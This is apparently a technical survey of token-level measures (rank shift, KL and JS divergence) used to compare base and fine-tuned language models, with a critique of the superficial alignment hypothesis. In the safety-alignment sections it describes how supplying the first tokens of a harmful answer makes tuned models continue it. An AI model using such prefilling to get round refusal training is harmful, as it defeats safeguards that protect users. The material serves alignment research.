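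Sampling responses can make tokens look shifted even when the model hasn't changed. With greedy decoding, comparing a model with itself correctly gives a base rank of 1 at every position. If the model samples its response, some tokens will not be the most probable ones. In the dog example, sampling the first token from the base model gives "What" or "Sure" 40% of the time, so the base model would appear to differ from itself at 40% of first positions.

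Sampling can also make a change look smaller. The tuned model samples "The" as its first token 9% of the time, and those responses count as unshifted there. Under greedy decoding, they would all have counted as marginal.

Counts from sampled and greedy responses are therefore not comparable. For sampled text, researchers can ignore the sampled token and find the base rank of the tuned model's most probable token at each position. Alternatively, they can subtract the sampled token's rank under the tuned model from its rank under the base model. This difference, called the rank shift, is zero when a model is compared with itself. For "Sure" it is $3 - 1 = 2$, while for "The" it is $1 - 2 = -1$. Positive and negative values can cancel in an average, so researchers should state whether they keep the sign.

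### Counts after SFT and reinforcement learning

Later studies used these measures to compare SFT with reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR). In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same 47,000 maths problems. For SFT, they had a larger Qwen3 model write solutions and kept those with correct answers. For RLVR, they used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score better than the others.

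They measured the KL divergence from the base model and the average rank shift on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, and IFEval, a test of following instructions. The SFT model in this table was trained on solutions without a long reasoning passage.

| Training | KL on MATH-500 | KL on IFEval | Average rank shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.372 | 0.283 | 10.6 |
| RLVR | 0.084 | 0.019 | 0.98 |

Both measures show a much larger change after SFT than after RLVR. Plots of individual responses show large rank shifts at many positions after SFT, while the RLVR model had shifts at only a few, all less than 10. The averages alone could not show that the shifts after SFT were widespread, because in a response of 1,000 tokens, one token with a rank shift of about 9,600 would account for the whole gap between 0.98 and 10.6.

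The type of training may not explain the entire difference. SFT used a learning rate fifty times that of RLVR, and its target solutions came from a different model. Each tuned model was also scored on its own responses, which differed greatly in length and style.

Huan and colleagues illustrate the contrast between RLVR and SFT with two examples. On a maths puzzle, 15 tokens changed rank after RLVR and 390 after SFT. On a request for a resignation email, the numbers were 14 and 158. But the RLVR model's email was only about 300 tokens long, while the SFT model fell into a loop and wrote well over 3,000, so roughly 4% to 5% of the tokens changed in both responses. The loop also distorts the SFT percentage, because repeated text is easy for any language model to predict. Neither the raw counts nor the percentages give a fair comparison for the email.

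In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) converted programming problems into everyday word problems, trained models to solve them using SFT and GRPO, and applied the original three classes to the trained models. Their counts appear below next to those for Llama-2-7b. All three comparisons used greedy tokens.

| Training | Starting model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
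| SFT and RLHF (Lin and colleagues) | Pretrained | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT (Zhang and colleagues) | Already tuned | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO (Zhang and colleagues) | Already tuned | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The first two rows measure different things. Zhang and colleagues call their starting models "base" models, but all three had already been instruction-tuned or distilled. Their SFT figures therefore show the effect of further fine-tuning on an existing assistant, whereas the Llama-2 figures cover all the training that turned a pretrained model into an assistant.

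The comparison between SFT and GRPO is closer, but the amount and mix of training differed. The SFT models trained for about 1,500 steps on a mixture of the new problems and ordinary maths, at five times GRPO's learning rate. The GRPO models trained for 190 steps with a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. In one of the GRPO runs, the KL from the starting model stayed below about 0.004, which is consistent with very few shifted tokens.

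Zhang and colleagues also compare the words that shifted. Prominent words included "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm" after SFT, and "count", "sum" and "operation" after GRPO. They conclude that SFT taught the models the style of the training data, while GRPO changed how the models reasoned.

A list of frequent shifted words is weak evidence for this. Common words will appear in such a list even if they rarely shift, and "sum" is bound to be common in solutions to number problems. *Sparse but Critical* reports that "the" was among the most frequent words at positions with high divergence, even though divergence was low at nearly all of its occurrences. A better measure would be the percentage of a word's occurrences that shifted.

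### Counting by divergence instead of rank

*Sparse but Critical* counts positions by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which avoids the problems of rank. Its main analysis compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by RLVR. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows relatively large increases in a token's probability. The other, SimpleRL, was trained with GRPO under tighter restrictions. Divergence was measured on the RLVR models' own sampled answers to AIME problems.

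DAPO left the JS divergence near zero at more than 83% of positions, and SimpleRL did so at more than 98%. Because the divergence depends on the two distributions and not on the token drawn, sampling does not create the false changes described above. The divergence also reflects changes in certainty. When the top token's probability rises from 0.40 to 0.99, its rank stays at 1, but the JS divergence is about 0.25. In some analyses, the team counts values above 0.1 as high.

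A near-zero divergence is a stricter condition than having the same top token, except where tokens are nearly tied, so the 83% for DAPO is not directly comparable to the 77.7% for Llama-2-7b. The proportion of unshifted tokens after DAPO was probably higher than 83%, since some positions with a noticeable divergence would have kept the same top token.

The team also trained Qwen2.5-32B with SFT and found large divergences at many more positions than after DAPO, which agrees with the counts by rank. The number of changed positions is not enough on its own, because it doesn't measure the size of the changes. In another experiment, DAPO with a tighter limit on probability increases changed fewer positions in a smaller maths model, but the largest changes were larger.

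None of these counts isolates preference tuning, which would require ranking tokens under the SFT checkpoint instead of the base model.

### Disagreement where the base model is uncertain

Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024), in *Nudging*, asked whether the base model's probabilities could predict where it would disagree with a tuned model. They compared Llama-2-70b, Gemma-2-27b and OLMo-7b with their tuned versions on 200 questions from each of three sets: school maths problems, general knowledge questions, and the 1,000 prompts used in the Llama-2 and Mistral study. They counted a position as shifted when the tuned model's most probable token was not among the base model's three most probable tokens.

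The two models disagreed more often when the base model was less certain. For Llama-2-70b on the maths problems, their top tokens differed at more than 90% of positions where the base model's top probability was below 0.1. Only 11% of positions had a top probability below 0.5, but these included over 80% of the shifted positions.

Part of this pattern comes from using ranks. If no token has a probability above 0.1, the probability is spread over at least ten tokens, and a slight change can bring a different one to the top. Where the base model gives one token 0.95, tuning has to shift much more probability to change the top token. High disagreement at uncertain positions therefore doesn't prove that tuning changed those distributions the most.

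The remaining shifted positions, fewer than 20% of the total, are stronger evidence of a real change. At these positions, the base model gave its top token at least half the probability, so the tuned model's preferred token, which ranked fourth or lower, had at most one sixth.

The divergence results in *Sparse but Critical* are a separate check because they do not depend on which token ranks first. The base model was already confident at most positions with little divergence. Large divergences were concentrated at uncertain positions with SimpleRL, but occurred at both confident and uncertain positions with DAPO. Near-ties therefore do not fully explain the link with uncertainty, and the strength of that link depends on the training.

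### Do few shifted tokens mean a superficial change?

Lin and colleagues regard their counts as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a language model gains nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and the later stages mostly teach it which style and format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues had proposed it earlier in 2023 in the LIMA paper, after SFT on only 1,000 examples produced a model whose answers compared well with ChatGPT's.

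The counts fit this idea because the shifted tokens were few and mostly stylistic, while the base and tuned models chose the same tokens where the responses stated facts. Lin and colleagues also tested the idea without changing any weights. They gave base models a 1,011-token prompt containing a general instruction and three example answers in the style of an assistant. GPT-4 and ChatGPT then rated the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and the ratings were averaged across those qualities.

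| Base model | With the prompt | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 4.74 | 4.67 |

If three examples in a prompt can produce answers this good, the base model must already have most of what it needs to write them. This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the token counts, since the base models wrote whole responses themselves. But the evidence is limited because several of the ratings, such as clarity and engagement, reward the style the examples demonstrate. Lin and colleagues accept that tuning may be necessary for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

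A more basic objection to the counts is that much of any text is easy to predict, so two competent language models will agree on many tokens whatever their training. If the tokenizer splits "Chihuahua" into several pieces, the last piece is almost certain once the others are in place, yet it counts as an unshifted token just like the first. The figure of 77.7% unshifted tokens therefore means little without a baseline. One could get a baseline by scoring the same responses with a base model of another size from the same family. The effect of tuning would look small if that model also disagreed with Llama-2-7b on a fifth of tokens, and large if it disagreed on only a twentieth.

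Teacher forcing also raises the agreement rate, because the base model predicts each token from the tuned model's earlier tokens and never has to continue from a different opening. If each token had an independent 77.7% chance of matching, the base model would reproduce the first 20 tokens less than 1% of the time. Matches aren't realistically independent, but the calculation shows how two models can agree at a high rate at each position and still produce very different responses.

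A single token can also change the meaning of an answer. Lin and colleagues asked two versions of Mistral-7B whether Facebook had changed its name. The base model with the special prompt correctly gave the new name, while the SFT version answered that it had not changed. A switch from "Yes" to "No" could add only one shifted token if the rest of the wrong answer followed from "No". The count would then be very small even though tuning had changed the content of the answer.

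Refusals can also contain few shifted tokens despite a large difference in safety between the models. With a plain template, Llama-2-7b scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety, compared with 5.00 for its chat version. But once the tuned model has begun a refusal with "I cannot", the base model may continue it in the same way, so most of the refusal's tokens can be unshifted.

The experiment by Huan and colleagues suggests that the amount of shift is a poor measure of how much a model's abilities changed. RLVR produced a smaller rank shift than SFT and moved fewer tokens, but it raised the MATH-500 score more, from 60.4% to 87.8%, while the SFT model reached 77.2%. RLVR also left the IFEval score almost unchanged at 70.0%, while SFT reduced it from 69.2% to 41.4%.

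Supporters of the hypothesis could reply that such a large gain from so few changes must rely on abilities the base model already had. *Sparse but Critical* offers some support for this, since it found that RLVR mainly redistributed probability among tokens that were already plausible under the base model at the positions that changed most. Further training would then bring out existing abilities, which can still matter a great deal to users.

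Results from Fei and colleagues support both parts of that description. They had a large base model write a response, but a small tuned model supplied the next word whenever the base model's top probability fell below a fixed threshold. The small model contributed about 10% of the tokens. These are the scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and on a task of joining the last letters of several words.

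| Task and models | Large base model | Small tuned model | Both together | Large tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-2 | 10.0% | 25.5% | 46.2% | 48.5% |
| Last letters, Gemma-2 | 6.7% | 4.7% | 86.0% | 82.0% |

The small models could not have solved most of these problems alone, so the large base models must have supplied much of the ability. But about a tenth of the tokens made the difference between failing most of the problems and solving nearly half or more. The low scores of the base models may partly reflect poor formatting. On GSM8K, for instance, the scoring program took the last number in the response as the answer, so it would have marked a base model wrong if the model solved the problem and then carried on with another question.

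Calling tuning "superficial" therefore makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the base model already had the knowledge and skills the tuned model uses. Low counts of shifted tokens are weak evidence for this, and the experiments with prompts and small helper models are stronger evidence. The second is that tuning makes little difference to what the model does. A count of shifted tokens cannot support this, because it counts a change from "Yes" to "No" the same as a change from "Hello" to "Hi".

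## Choosing whose text the two models are scored on

Nearly all the counts in the previous section come from text that the tuned model wrote. The text could also come from the base model, a person, or another language model. The choice matters because a comparison covers only the prefixes in the text, and tuning may have changed the predictions a lot after one prefix and hardly at all after another.

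### What each kind of text can answer

Scoring both models on text from the tuned model shows where the assistant's behavior in use departs from that of its base model. *Sparse but Critical* uses responses from the RLVR model because the divergence along each one shows how the base model would have to change to produce the same response.

Scoring both models on the base model's responses shows how tuning affected the continuations that the base model tends to write. Suppose the base model often answers a question with more questions, and tuning nearly stops this. The tuned model's responses will rarely begin that way, so scoring the models on them will mostly miss any change in what the model predicts after such an opening. Scoring them on the base model's responses can capture that change.

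Text from a third writer shows how both models treat one kind of material, such as harmful answers or the rejected responses in a preference dataset. It also gives several tuned models the same prefixes. If each tuned model is scored on its own responses, differences between those responses affect the comparison. The Qwen Pilot Team raises this problem with its own comparison of SFT and RLVR. The SFT model's large divergences occurred mostly where the base model was uncertain, but the team notes that the base model may simply be less certain on the SFT model's outputs.

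*Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem with a shared set of 320 responses, which a base model and a teacher model wrote jointly. It compares the base model with two distilled students on these fixed tokens and prefixes. The comparison uses only the 97,122 of 996,919 positions where the base model and the teacher had a JS divergence above 0.06, so it would miss places where a student began close to the teacher and then moved away.

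The base model's text also tends to be more varied. *The Alignment Tax* sampled ten answers to each of 200 questions from Qwen3-14B-Base and from its instruct version, then grouped answers that shared enough pairs of neighbouring words. The ten answers formed 9.26 groups on average for the base model and 3.58 for the instruct model. All ten fell into a single group on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the instruct model. An average over the base model's text therefore includes many more different prefixes per prompt and will probably need more responses to become stable.

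### One pair of models, two profiles

The dog example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose tuning changed position 2 less than in the earlier version, so that the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model is 0.02 after "Sure", 0.10 after "The" and 1.50 after "What". The two models begin responses with these words at very different rates.

| First token | KL at position 2 | Share of tuned text | Contribution | Share of base text | Contribution |
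|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| "The" | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| "What" | 1.50 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| Average | | | 0.042 | | 0.586 |

For the same two models and the same prompt, the average at position 2 is fourteen times as large on the base model's text as on the tuned model's. Almost all of the difference comes from responses that begin with "What", which make up about a third of the base model's responses and one in a hundred of the tuned model's.

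At position 1, the prefix is only the prompt, so the KL is 2.40 nats whichever model wrote the text. It then falls to 0.042 nats along the tuned model's text, a factor of 57, but only to 0.586 nats along the base model's text, a factor of four. Two researchers who both measured correctly could therefore report different findings, one that tuning affected almost nothing but the first token, and the other that the effect fades gradually.

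The text may not always have this effect. If the largest change at position 2 had followed "Sure", the tuned model's text would have given the flatter profile. Qi and colleagues found the early peak after DPO using only generated responses, so it doesn't show how quickly the divergence would fall along other text.

### Matching the text to the divergence

The chain rule holds only if the first model in the divergence wrote the prefixes. The two directions of the divergence and three kinds of text make six combinations, and only two of them give a term in the chain rule's sum.

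| Scoring text | KL of tuned against base | KL of base against tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled from the tuned model | A term of the chain rule | Not a term |
| Sampled from the base model | Not a term | A term of the chain rule |
| Written by a third party | Not a term | Not a term |

The tuned model's text is the right choice for measuring the KL that the RLHF penalty restrains. In the example, position 1 accounts for 98% of the two-token total on that text, but would appear to account for only 80% on the base model's text.

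The Jensen–Shannon divergence between whole responses requires text from both models. *Sparse but Critical* proves that it splits into a sum over positions when half the prefixes come from each model, but the term at each position is not the ordinary JS divergence. It replaces the equal weights on the two models with

$$\alpha_t = \frac{P(y_{<t} \mid x)}{P(y_{<t} \mid x) + Q(y_{<t} \mid x)}$$

for the tuned model and $1 - \alpha_t$ for the base model. Here $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the tuned and base models give to the prefix.

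These weights make sense if the JS divergence is seen as a measure of how well a reader could guess which model wrote a response. After "What", $\alpha_2$ is 0.01 divided by 0.36, or about 0.03. The reader is already 97% sure that the base model is the author, so the second token can add at most 0.13 nats of information about the author, however much the two models' predictions for it differ. The ordinary JS divergence at that position could be as high as 0.69 nats. The average of ordinary JS values over both models' text is still a reasonable summary.

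### Both models' text in one experiment

In *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (August 2026), Shao and colleagues scored text from the model before and after training, though they studied distillation rather than preference tuning. A small student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned from the larger Qwen3-8B's predictions on responses the student had written to hard maths problems. The original and trained students then answered the same set of problems, and both checkpoints scored both sets of answers, 1.84 million tokens in total.

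For each token, the study takes the log-probability under the trained model minus the log-probability under the original model. The difference was larger than 1 nat in either direction at 8.5% of tokens in the trained model's text and 7.1% in the original model's text. A difference of 1 nat means that training made the token about 2.7 times more or less probable. The trained model's text had a long tail of tokens that had become more probable, while many tokens in the original model's text had become less probable.

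For any two models that differ, the average difference would have opposite signs on the two models' text. When the tuned model samples the token, the expected difference is the KL of the tuned model against the base model, which is never negative. When the base model samples it, the expected difference is minus the KL in the other direction, which is never positive. In the dog example, the averages at position 1 are +2.40 on the tuned model's text and −2.24 on the base model's. This reasoning applies to the experiment because both checkpoints sampled at temperature 1 without cutting off unlikely tokens.

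The two percentages are more informative than the lean. They are close, so there is no sign here of a gap like the fourteenfold one in the invented example. But they don't measure how large the changes were, and both combine all positions, so the profiles along the two texts could still differ at the start.

The threshold also affects gains and losses differently. A token whose probability was above 0.37 cannot gain a full nat, because its probability cannot exceed 1. A rise from 0.40 to 0.99 is a gain of 0.91 nats and is not counted, while a fall from 0.99 to 0.30 is counted.

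### Harmful answers written by a third model

The best-known positional profile for safety training uses text that neither model wrote. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version and Gemma-7B with its instruction-tuned version. They took the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and generated an answer to each with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that did not refuse. For each pair, they computed the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model at every position in those answers.

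In both families, the KL was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi, Panda and colleagues conclude that most of the KL produced by safety training is in the opening tokens.

The measurement supports a slightly different conclusion, because a budget is a total divided among positions, and the chain rule gives that division only along the tuned model's own text. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its responses to these requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma model opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time, so their own text almost never contains the prefixes in the harmful answers. The profile shows that once a harmful answer is under way, the tuned model predicts its continuation much as the base model does. It doesn't show how much the two models differ in the later part of a refusal, which is what the tuned model nearly always writes. The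 team's separate test of refusal openings, described in the next section, addresses that question more directly.

This objection doesn't affect the value at position 1, which depends only on the requests. The harmful answers affect the values from position 2 onwards, and therefore how steeply the profile falls.

The team also explains why tuning might leave later positions in such text nearly unchanged. In SFT, the model imitates answers written by people, who don't naturally begin to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, the reward depends on responses that the model generates itself. Once the model nearly always refuses, it rarely produces the opening of a harmful answer, so it gets almost no training on what should follow. If this is right, tuning may have changed the model's predictions least after prefixes that the tuned model rarely writes, which is the reverse of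 what happened after "What" in the invented example.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured the KL between the aligned and base versions of Llama-3.1-8B on text generated by normal decoding in response to HEx-PHI requests. The KL fell from about 1.8 nats in the early positions to about 0.5 in the late ones. An early peak on harmful requests therefore doesn't depend on having a third model write the answers. Half a nat per position is still noticeable, though, and over a hundred positions it would add up to far more than the peak.

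The subject of the text can matter as much as its author. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains a reasoning model for safety with verifiable rewards, so its results concern RLVR rather than preference tuning. It measures the KL of the trained model against its base at each position, averaged over each of two fixed datasets. The KL was high throughout the response on safety data and very low on general data. The positional profile of the same pair of checkpoints therefore depends on the dataset, and a result from harmful requests is weak evidence of how the model's answers to ordinary questions changed.

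Bach and colleagues report a similar contrast by counting the tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. At early positions, they found about 45 such tokens in harmful contexts and 30 in benign ones. At later positions, the counts fell to about 35 and 25. However, they compared Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta tuned from a different base model, so some of the differences may not come from tuning.

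### Rejected responses after DPO

Unlike RLHF, DPO trains directly on responses that the model might never write, because every training pair includes a rejected response. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, measured what happens to such responses token by token. They applied DPO to versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B that had lost their built-in safety behaviour, and compared each tuned model with its starting checkpoint. This isolates preference tuning, which few of the other measurements do.

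The scoring texts were 200 unsafe responses from the rejected side of held-out preference pairs. For each token $y_t$, the study computes a suppression value:

$$\delta_t = \log q_t(y_t) - \log p_t(y_t)$$

$q_t$ comes from the starting checkpoint and $p_t$ from the tuned model, so a positive $\delta_t$ means tuning made the unsafe token less likely. Kumar and colleagues averaged $\delta_t$ at each position up to 128 for standard DPO and for their own variant, Staged-Competence. The variant sorts the training pairs from easy to hard and trains in three stages. After each stage, the current model becomes the new reference model.

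| Averaged over the three models | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Mean suppression at positions 20 to 100 | 3.3 nats | 9.0 nats |
| Typical factor by which a token became less likely | 27 | 8,100 |
| Harmful responses on three safety benchmarks | 23.5% | 9.9% |

Even standard DPO made these tokens much less likely well into the response, whereas the Llama-2 and Gemma comparison found only small changes late in the harmful answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training may explain part of the difference, since DPO had trained these models to lower the probability of whole responses like the ones in the test. The measures also differ. The suppression value depends on a single token and can be very large where that token was already unlikely.

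Kumar and colleagues conclude that the staged variant extends safety training deeper into the response. Their results show stronger suppression, but don't clearly show that it extends deeper. Suppression summed over all positions rose about threefold, while the mean at positions 20 to 100 rose 2.7-fold, so the later positions gained no more than the response as a whole. Suppression may simply have risen across the whole response. Replacing the reference model after each stage also lets the model move further from its starting point, because the reference limits how far it can move.

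Suppression on a third party's text is not an estimate of the KL in either direction. If $r_t$ is the distribution from which the writer drew the next token, the expected suppression is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t \sim r_t}[\delta_t] = \mathrm{KL}(r_t \,\|\, p_t) - \mathrm{KL}(r_t \,\|\, q_t)$$

Average suppression is how much worse the tuned model predicts the writer's text than the base model does. It can be zero even when the two models disagree strongly. In the dog example, if the writer opens with "Sure" 40% of the time and "The" 60% of the time, the average change at position 1 is almost zero because the rise of "Sure" cancels the fall of "The". Yet the KL divergence of the tuned model from the base model there is 2.40 nats. The model may therefore have changed even where the suppression curve is flat, so anyone with both full distributions should plot the KL as well.

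A large drop in the probability of rejected responses also does not show that the chosen ones became more likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) explains that DPO and similar losses depend only on the gap between the two. Training can widen that gap while making both less likely if the weight changes that lower a rejected response's probability also tend to lower the chosen one's. The risk is greater when the gradients for the two responses point in similar directions and differ in size. Scoring the chosen responses from the same pairs would show whether this had happened.

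Text that doesn't come from the model being tuned can also produce a very small measured change. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) scored image-reading models on 200 heavily revised responses from datasets made with GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images. DPO alone barely changed the average log-probability of the responses' tokens, and the average KL between the tuned model and its starting point stayed small. When the model went through an additional alignment stage before DPO, its final KL from the original base model was nearly ten times as large. The paper infers that DPO is not effective at teaching a model preferred responses it would not have written itself. That is plausible, but the small KL on these 200 responses doesn't show that DPO left the model's own responses unchanged.

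### What an improbable text can and cannot show

Scoring the two models on text that the tuned model would almost never write shows how they would continue if a response had begun that way. This is useful when the beginning might come from elsewhere, for example when a user edits the start of a response or another program supplies it. It is also the only practical way to study rare prefixes, since a thousand ordinary responses might not contain one.

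It cannot show how much such prefixes matter in ordinary use. If the tuned model writes a certain opening once in a thousand responses, a KL of 5 nats at the next position adds only 0.005 nats to the average along the tuned model's own text. In the example above, the KL after "What" is 1.50 whichever model wrote the text, but "What" accounts for 36% of the average at position 2 along the tuned model's text and 90% along the base model's.

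A high KL late in a harmful answer also doesn't show what the tuned model would do there. The model might refuse or continue in a different style. To tell these apart, one has to look at which tokens gained probability or let the model finish the response.

### Scoring on both models' text

The safest approach is to have both models answer the same prompts and to score all the responses under both models. Scoring gives two full distributions at each position, so computing the KL in both directions takes almost no extra compute. The result is four profiles, one for each combination of text and KL direction. Comparing the two texts in one direction shows the effect of the text. The two combinations that match the chain rule also show how each total KL is divided among positions. Text from a third writer is worth adding when the question concerns a particular kind of material.

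If both texts use the same prompts, with the same number of responses to each, and the sums are exact, the value at position 1 in each direction should be the same on both texts apart from rounding. If it isn't, the prompt template or the special tokens probably differ, and the values at later positions can't be trusted either.

From position 2 onwards, a disagreement between the KL results on the two models' texts shows which openings the later changes follow. If the KL falls quickly along the tuned model's text but slowly along the base model's, most of the difference in use comes at the start of the response, but tuning also changed the predictions that follow openings the tuned model now rarely uses. If the KL falls more slowly along the tuned model's text, the later changes follow openings that tuning introduced. For example, the tuned model may use a new layout for the answer after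 "Sure", an opening that base responses seldom contain.

Grouping responses by their first token can show where the disagreement comes from. In the dog example, both texts give the same three values at position 2 (0.02, 0.10 and 1.50), so the whole disagreement comes from how often each opening occurs. At later positions, responses with the same first token have different prefixes, so the two texts' values within a group will no longer match exactly. If they differ greatly, grouping by the first two or three tokens may help, as long as each group contains enough responses.

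The two models can disagree about when to stop, which has little to do with the content of the answers. Base models often continue after they have answered, for instance by making up another question. Once the answer is complete, the tuned model might give the end-of-response marker a probability of 0.99 and the base model only 0.01. The KL of tuned against base is then about 4.5 nats, assuming that the remaining probability is spread in the same proportions, and every later position follows text that the tuned model would have ended. To avoid mistaking this disagreement for a late change in style or knowledge, one can plot base responses twice, once in full and once only up to the first point where the tuned model's most probable token is the end marker.

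## How the prompt and the preceding text affect later positions

The preceding text also affects how to interpret Lin and colleagues' finding that tuned models differ less from their base models later in a response. They averaged three measures at each position. The KL divergence fell as the responses went on, while the base model's probability for the tuned model's token rose, sometimes coming close to 1 by the end. That token's average rank under the base model dropped below 5 soon after position 5.

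The curve could fall even if tuning changed how the model behaves throughout a response, because the opening tokens may move the base model's predictions towards the tuned model's. By position 20, the base model has read 19 tokens that the tuned model wrote. If they begin "Thank you for asking! The", they look like the start of an assistant's answer, and the base model may continue in the same way. Lin and colleagues note that untuned models can write a fluent answer after that opening alone. The fall in the curve is therefore not enough to show that tuning changed only how responses begin.

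### A decline without any tuning

The same kind of decline appears when one model reads the same text after two different prompts. *Take Off the Training Wheels Progressive In-Context Learning for Effective Alignment* (2025) compares a model's predictions along a user's query with and without worked examples before it. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions was large at the start of the query and shrank at later positions. The weights were identical, so the shared text must have made the predictions more similar.

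In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) compared the token predictions of Mistral-7B-v0.2, a base model, with and without URIAL, Lin and colleagues' prompt containing three example answers. Across 25 responses from an instruction dataset, the predictions differed substantially for only the first few tokens, after which the KL divergence between them was close to zero.

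A curve that starts high and falls quickly is therefore not enough to show that tuning acted only on the opening.

### A model in which tuning only selects

The rival explanation can be stated exactly as a strict version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which tuning only selects the replies that an assistant would write. Suppose a base model continues a prompt with such a reply 5% of the time, and with something else, such as further questions, the rest of the time. The tuned model then always writes an assistant reply, and chooses among these replies with the same relative frequencies as the base model.

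Let $A$ be the distribution over assistant replies, $B$ the distribution over other continuations, and $w = 0.05$ the starting weight of $A$. The base model is then a mixture:

$$Q(y \mid x) = w\,A(y \mid x) + (1 - w)\,B(y \mid x)$$

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, use a mixture of this form, with a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, to study how prompts change a model's behaviour. The weights are fixed only until the model reads some text. Each new token then raises the weight of the component that made it more likely. By Bayes' rule, the weight $w_t$ before position $t$ changes according to

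$$\frac{w_{t+1}}{1 - w_{t+1}} = \frac{w_t}{1 - w_t} \times \frac{a_t(y_t)}{b_t(y_t)}$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the next-token distributions of the two components.

The base model's own prediction at position $t$ is $q_t = w_t a_t + (1 - w_t) b_t$. Since the tuned model always follows $a_t$, the base model gives every token at least $w_t$ times the probability that the tuned model gives it. The log ratio $\log(p_t/q_t)$ can therefore never exceed $\log(1/w_t)$, and neither can its average:

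$$D_t \le \log \frac{1}{w_t}$$

If each opening token is 18 times likelier in an assistant reply than in other text, the limit falls very quickly.

| Opening tokens read | Odds of an assistant reply | Weight $w_t$ | Highest possible KL, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 18 to 19 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 324 to 19 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 5,832 to 19 | 0.997 | 0.003 |

In this example, the tuned model always writes an assistant reply, and in that sense it differs from the base model after every prefix. But once the tuned model has written two tokens, the KL divergence between the two models cannot exceed 0.06 nats.

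The total KL over a response is also limited. The base model gives any whole response at least 5% of the probability that the tuned model gives it, so the log ratio for a response is at most $\log 20$, or 3.00 nats. By the chain rule, the KL values at all positions, averaged over the tuned model's own samples, also add up to at most 3.00 nats, which is an average of at most 0.01 nats per token in a 300-token response. The average KL per token must decline as responses get longer, however large the first value is.

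Each token lowers the limit for the next position by exactly its log ratio, so the limits also show how much of the total each token uses. In the table, the first token uses 2.28 nats and the second uses 0.66, which leaves 0.06 for the rest of the response.

The dog example fits the same model. With $w = 0.05$, assistant replies contribute 0.045 of the base model's 0.05 probability for "Sure", so their weight rises to 0.90 after "Sure". The KL at position 1 is 2.40 nats. For all later positions, their total KL can average at most 0.60 nats across responses.

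In this model, the KL can peak after the start of a response. If assistant replies and other text began with the same words and differed only in a closing reminder, the KL would be close to zero until the reminder and then jump. The early peak appears because assistant replies have distinctive openings. The upper limit on the KL can also rise within a response. After "The", the weight of assistant replies falls to 0.0075, which raises the limit at the next position to 4.89 nats.

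### When tuning leaves other replies some weight

Real preference tuning is unlikely to remove all other continuations. In a milder version of the model, tuning raises the weight on assistant replies from 5% to 99%. The remaining 1% makes little difference on text the tuned model generates itself, but a large difference on other text. If someone supplies an opening whose tokens are each 18 times more likely in other text than in assistant replies, three of those tokens cut the tuned model's weight on assistant replies from 99% to under 2%. The tuned model then predicts much as the base model does, because both now put most of their weight on the other kind of text.

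This would explain the low KL that Qi, Panda and colleagues measured late in harmful answers written by another model. It also fits another of their experiments, in which tuned models continued a harmful answer from its first few tokens. The rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens.

### What would contradict the selection model

Saying that tuning selected a component of the base model explains very little unless the component's starting weight is known. Almost any tuned model can count as a component if the weight $w$ is small enough, because the base model only has to give every response at least $w$ times the tuned model's probability. The claim is testable only if it states the weight, for example that tuning selected replies the base model already wrote 5% of the time.

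If the component's weight is specified, a single response can refute the mixture model. When the tuned model's log-probability for a response exceeds the base model's by 10 nats, the weight can be at most $e^{-10}$, or about 0.005%. This test requires only the probabilities of the tokens in the response.

A second test is whether the average total exceeds $\log(1/w)$ by more than sampling error. If it does, simple selection is not enough to explain it. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) measures this total against an SFT checkpoint, using exact sums along one sampled response to each of 256 prompts.

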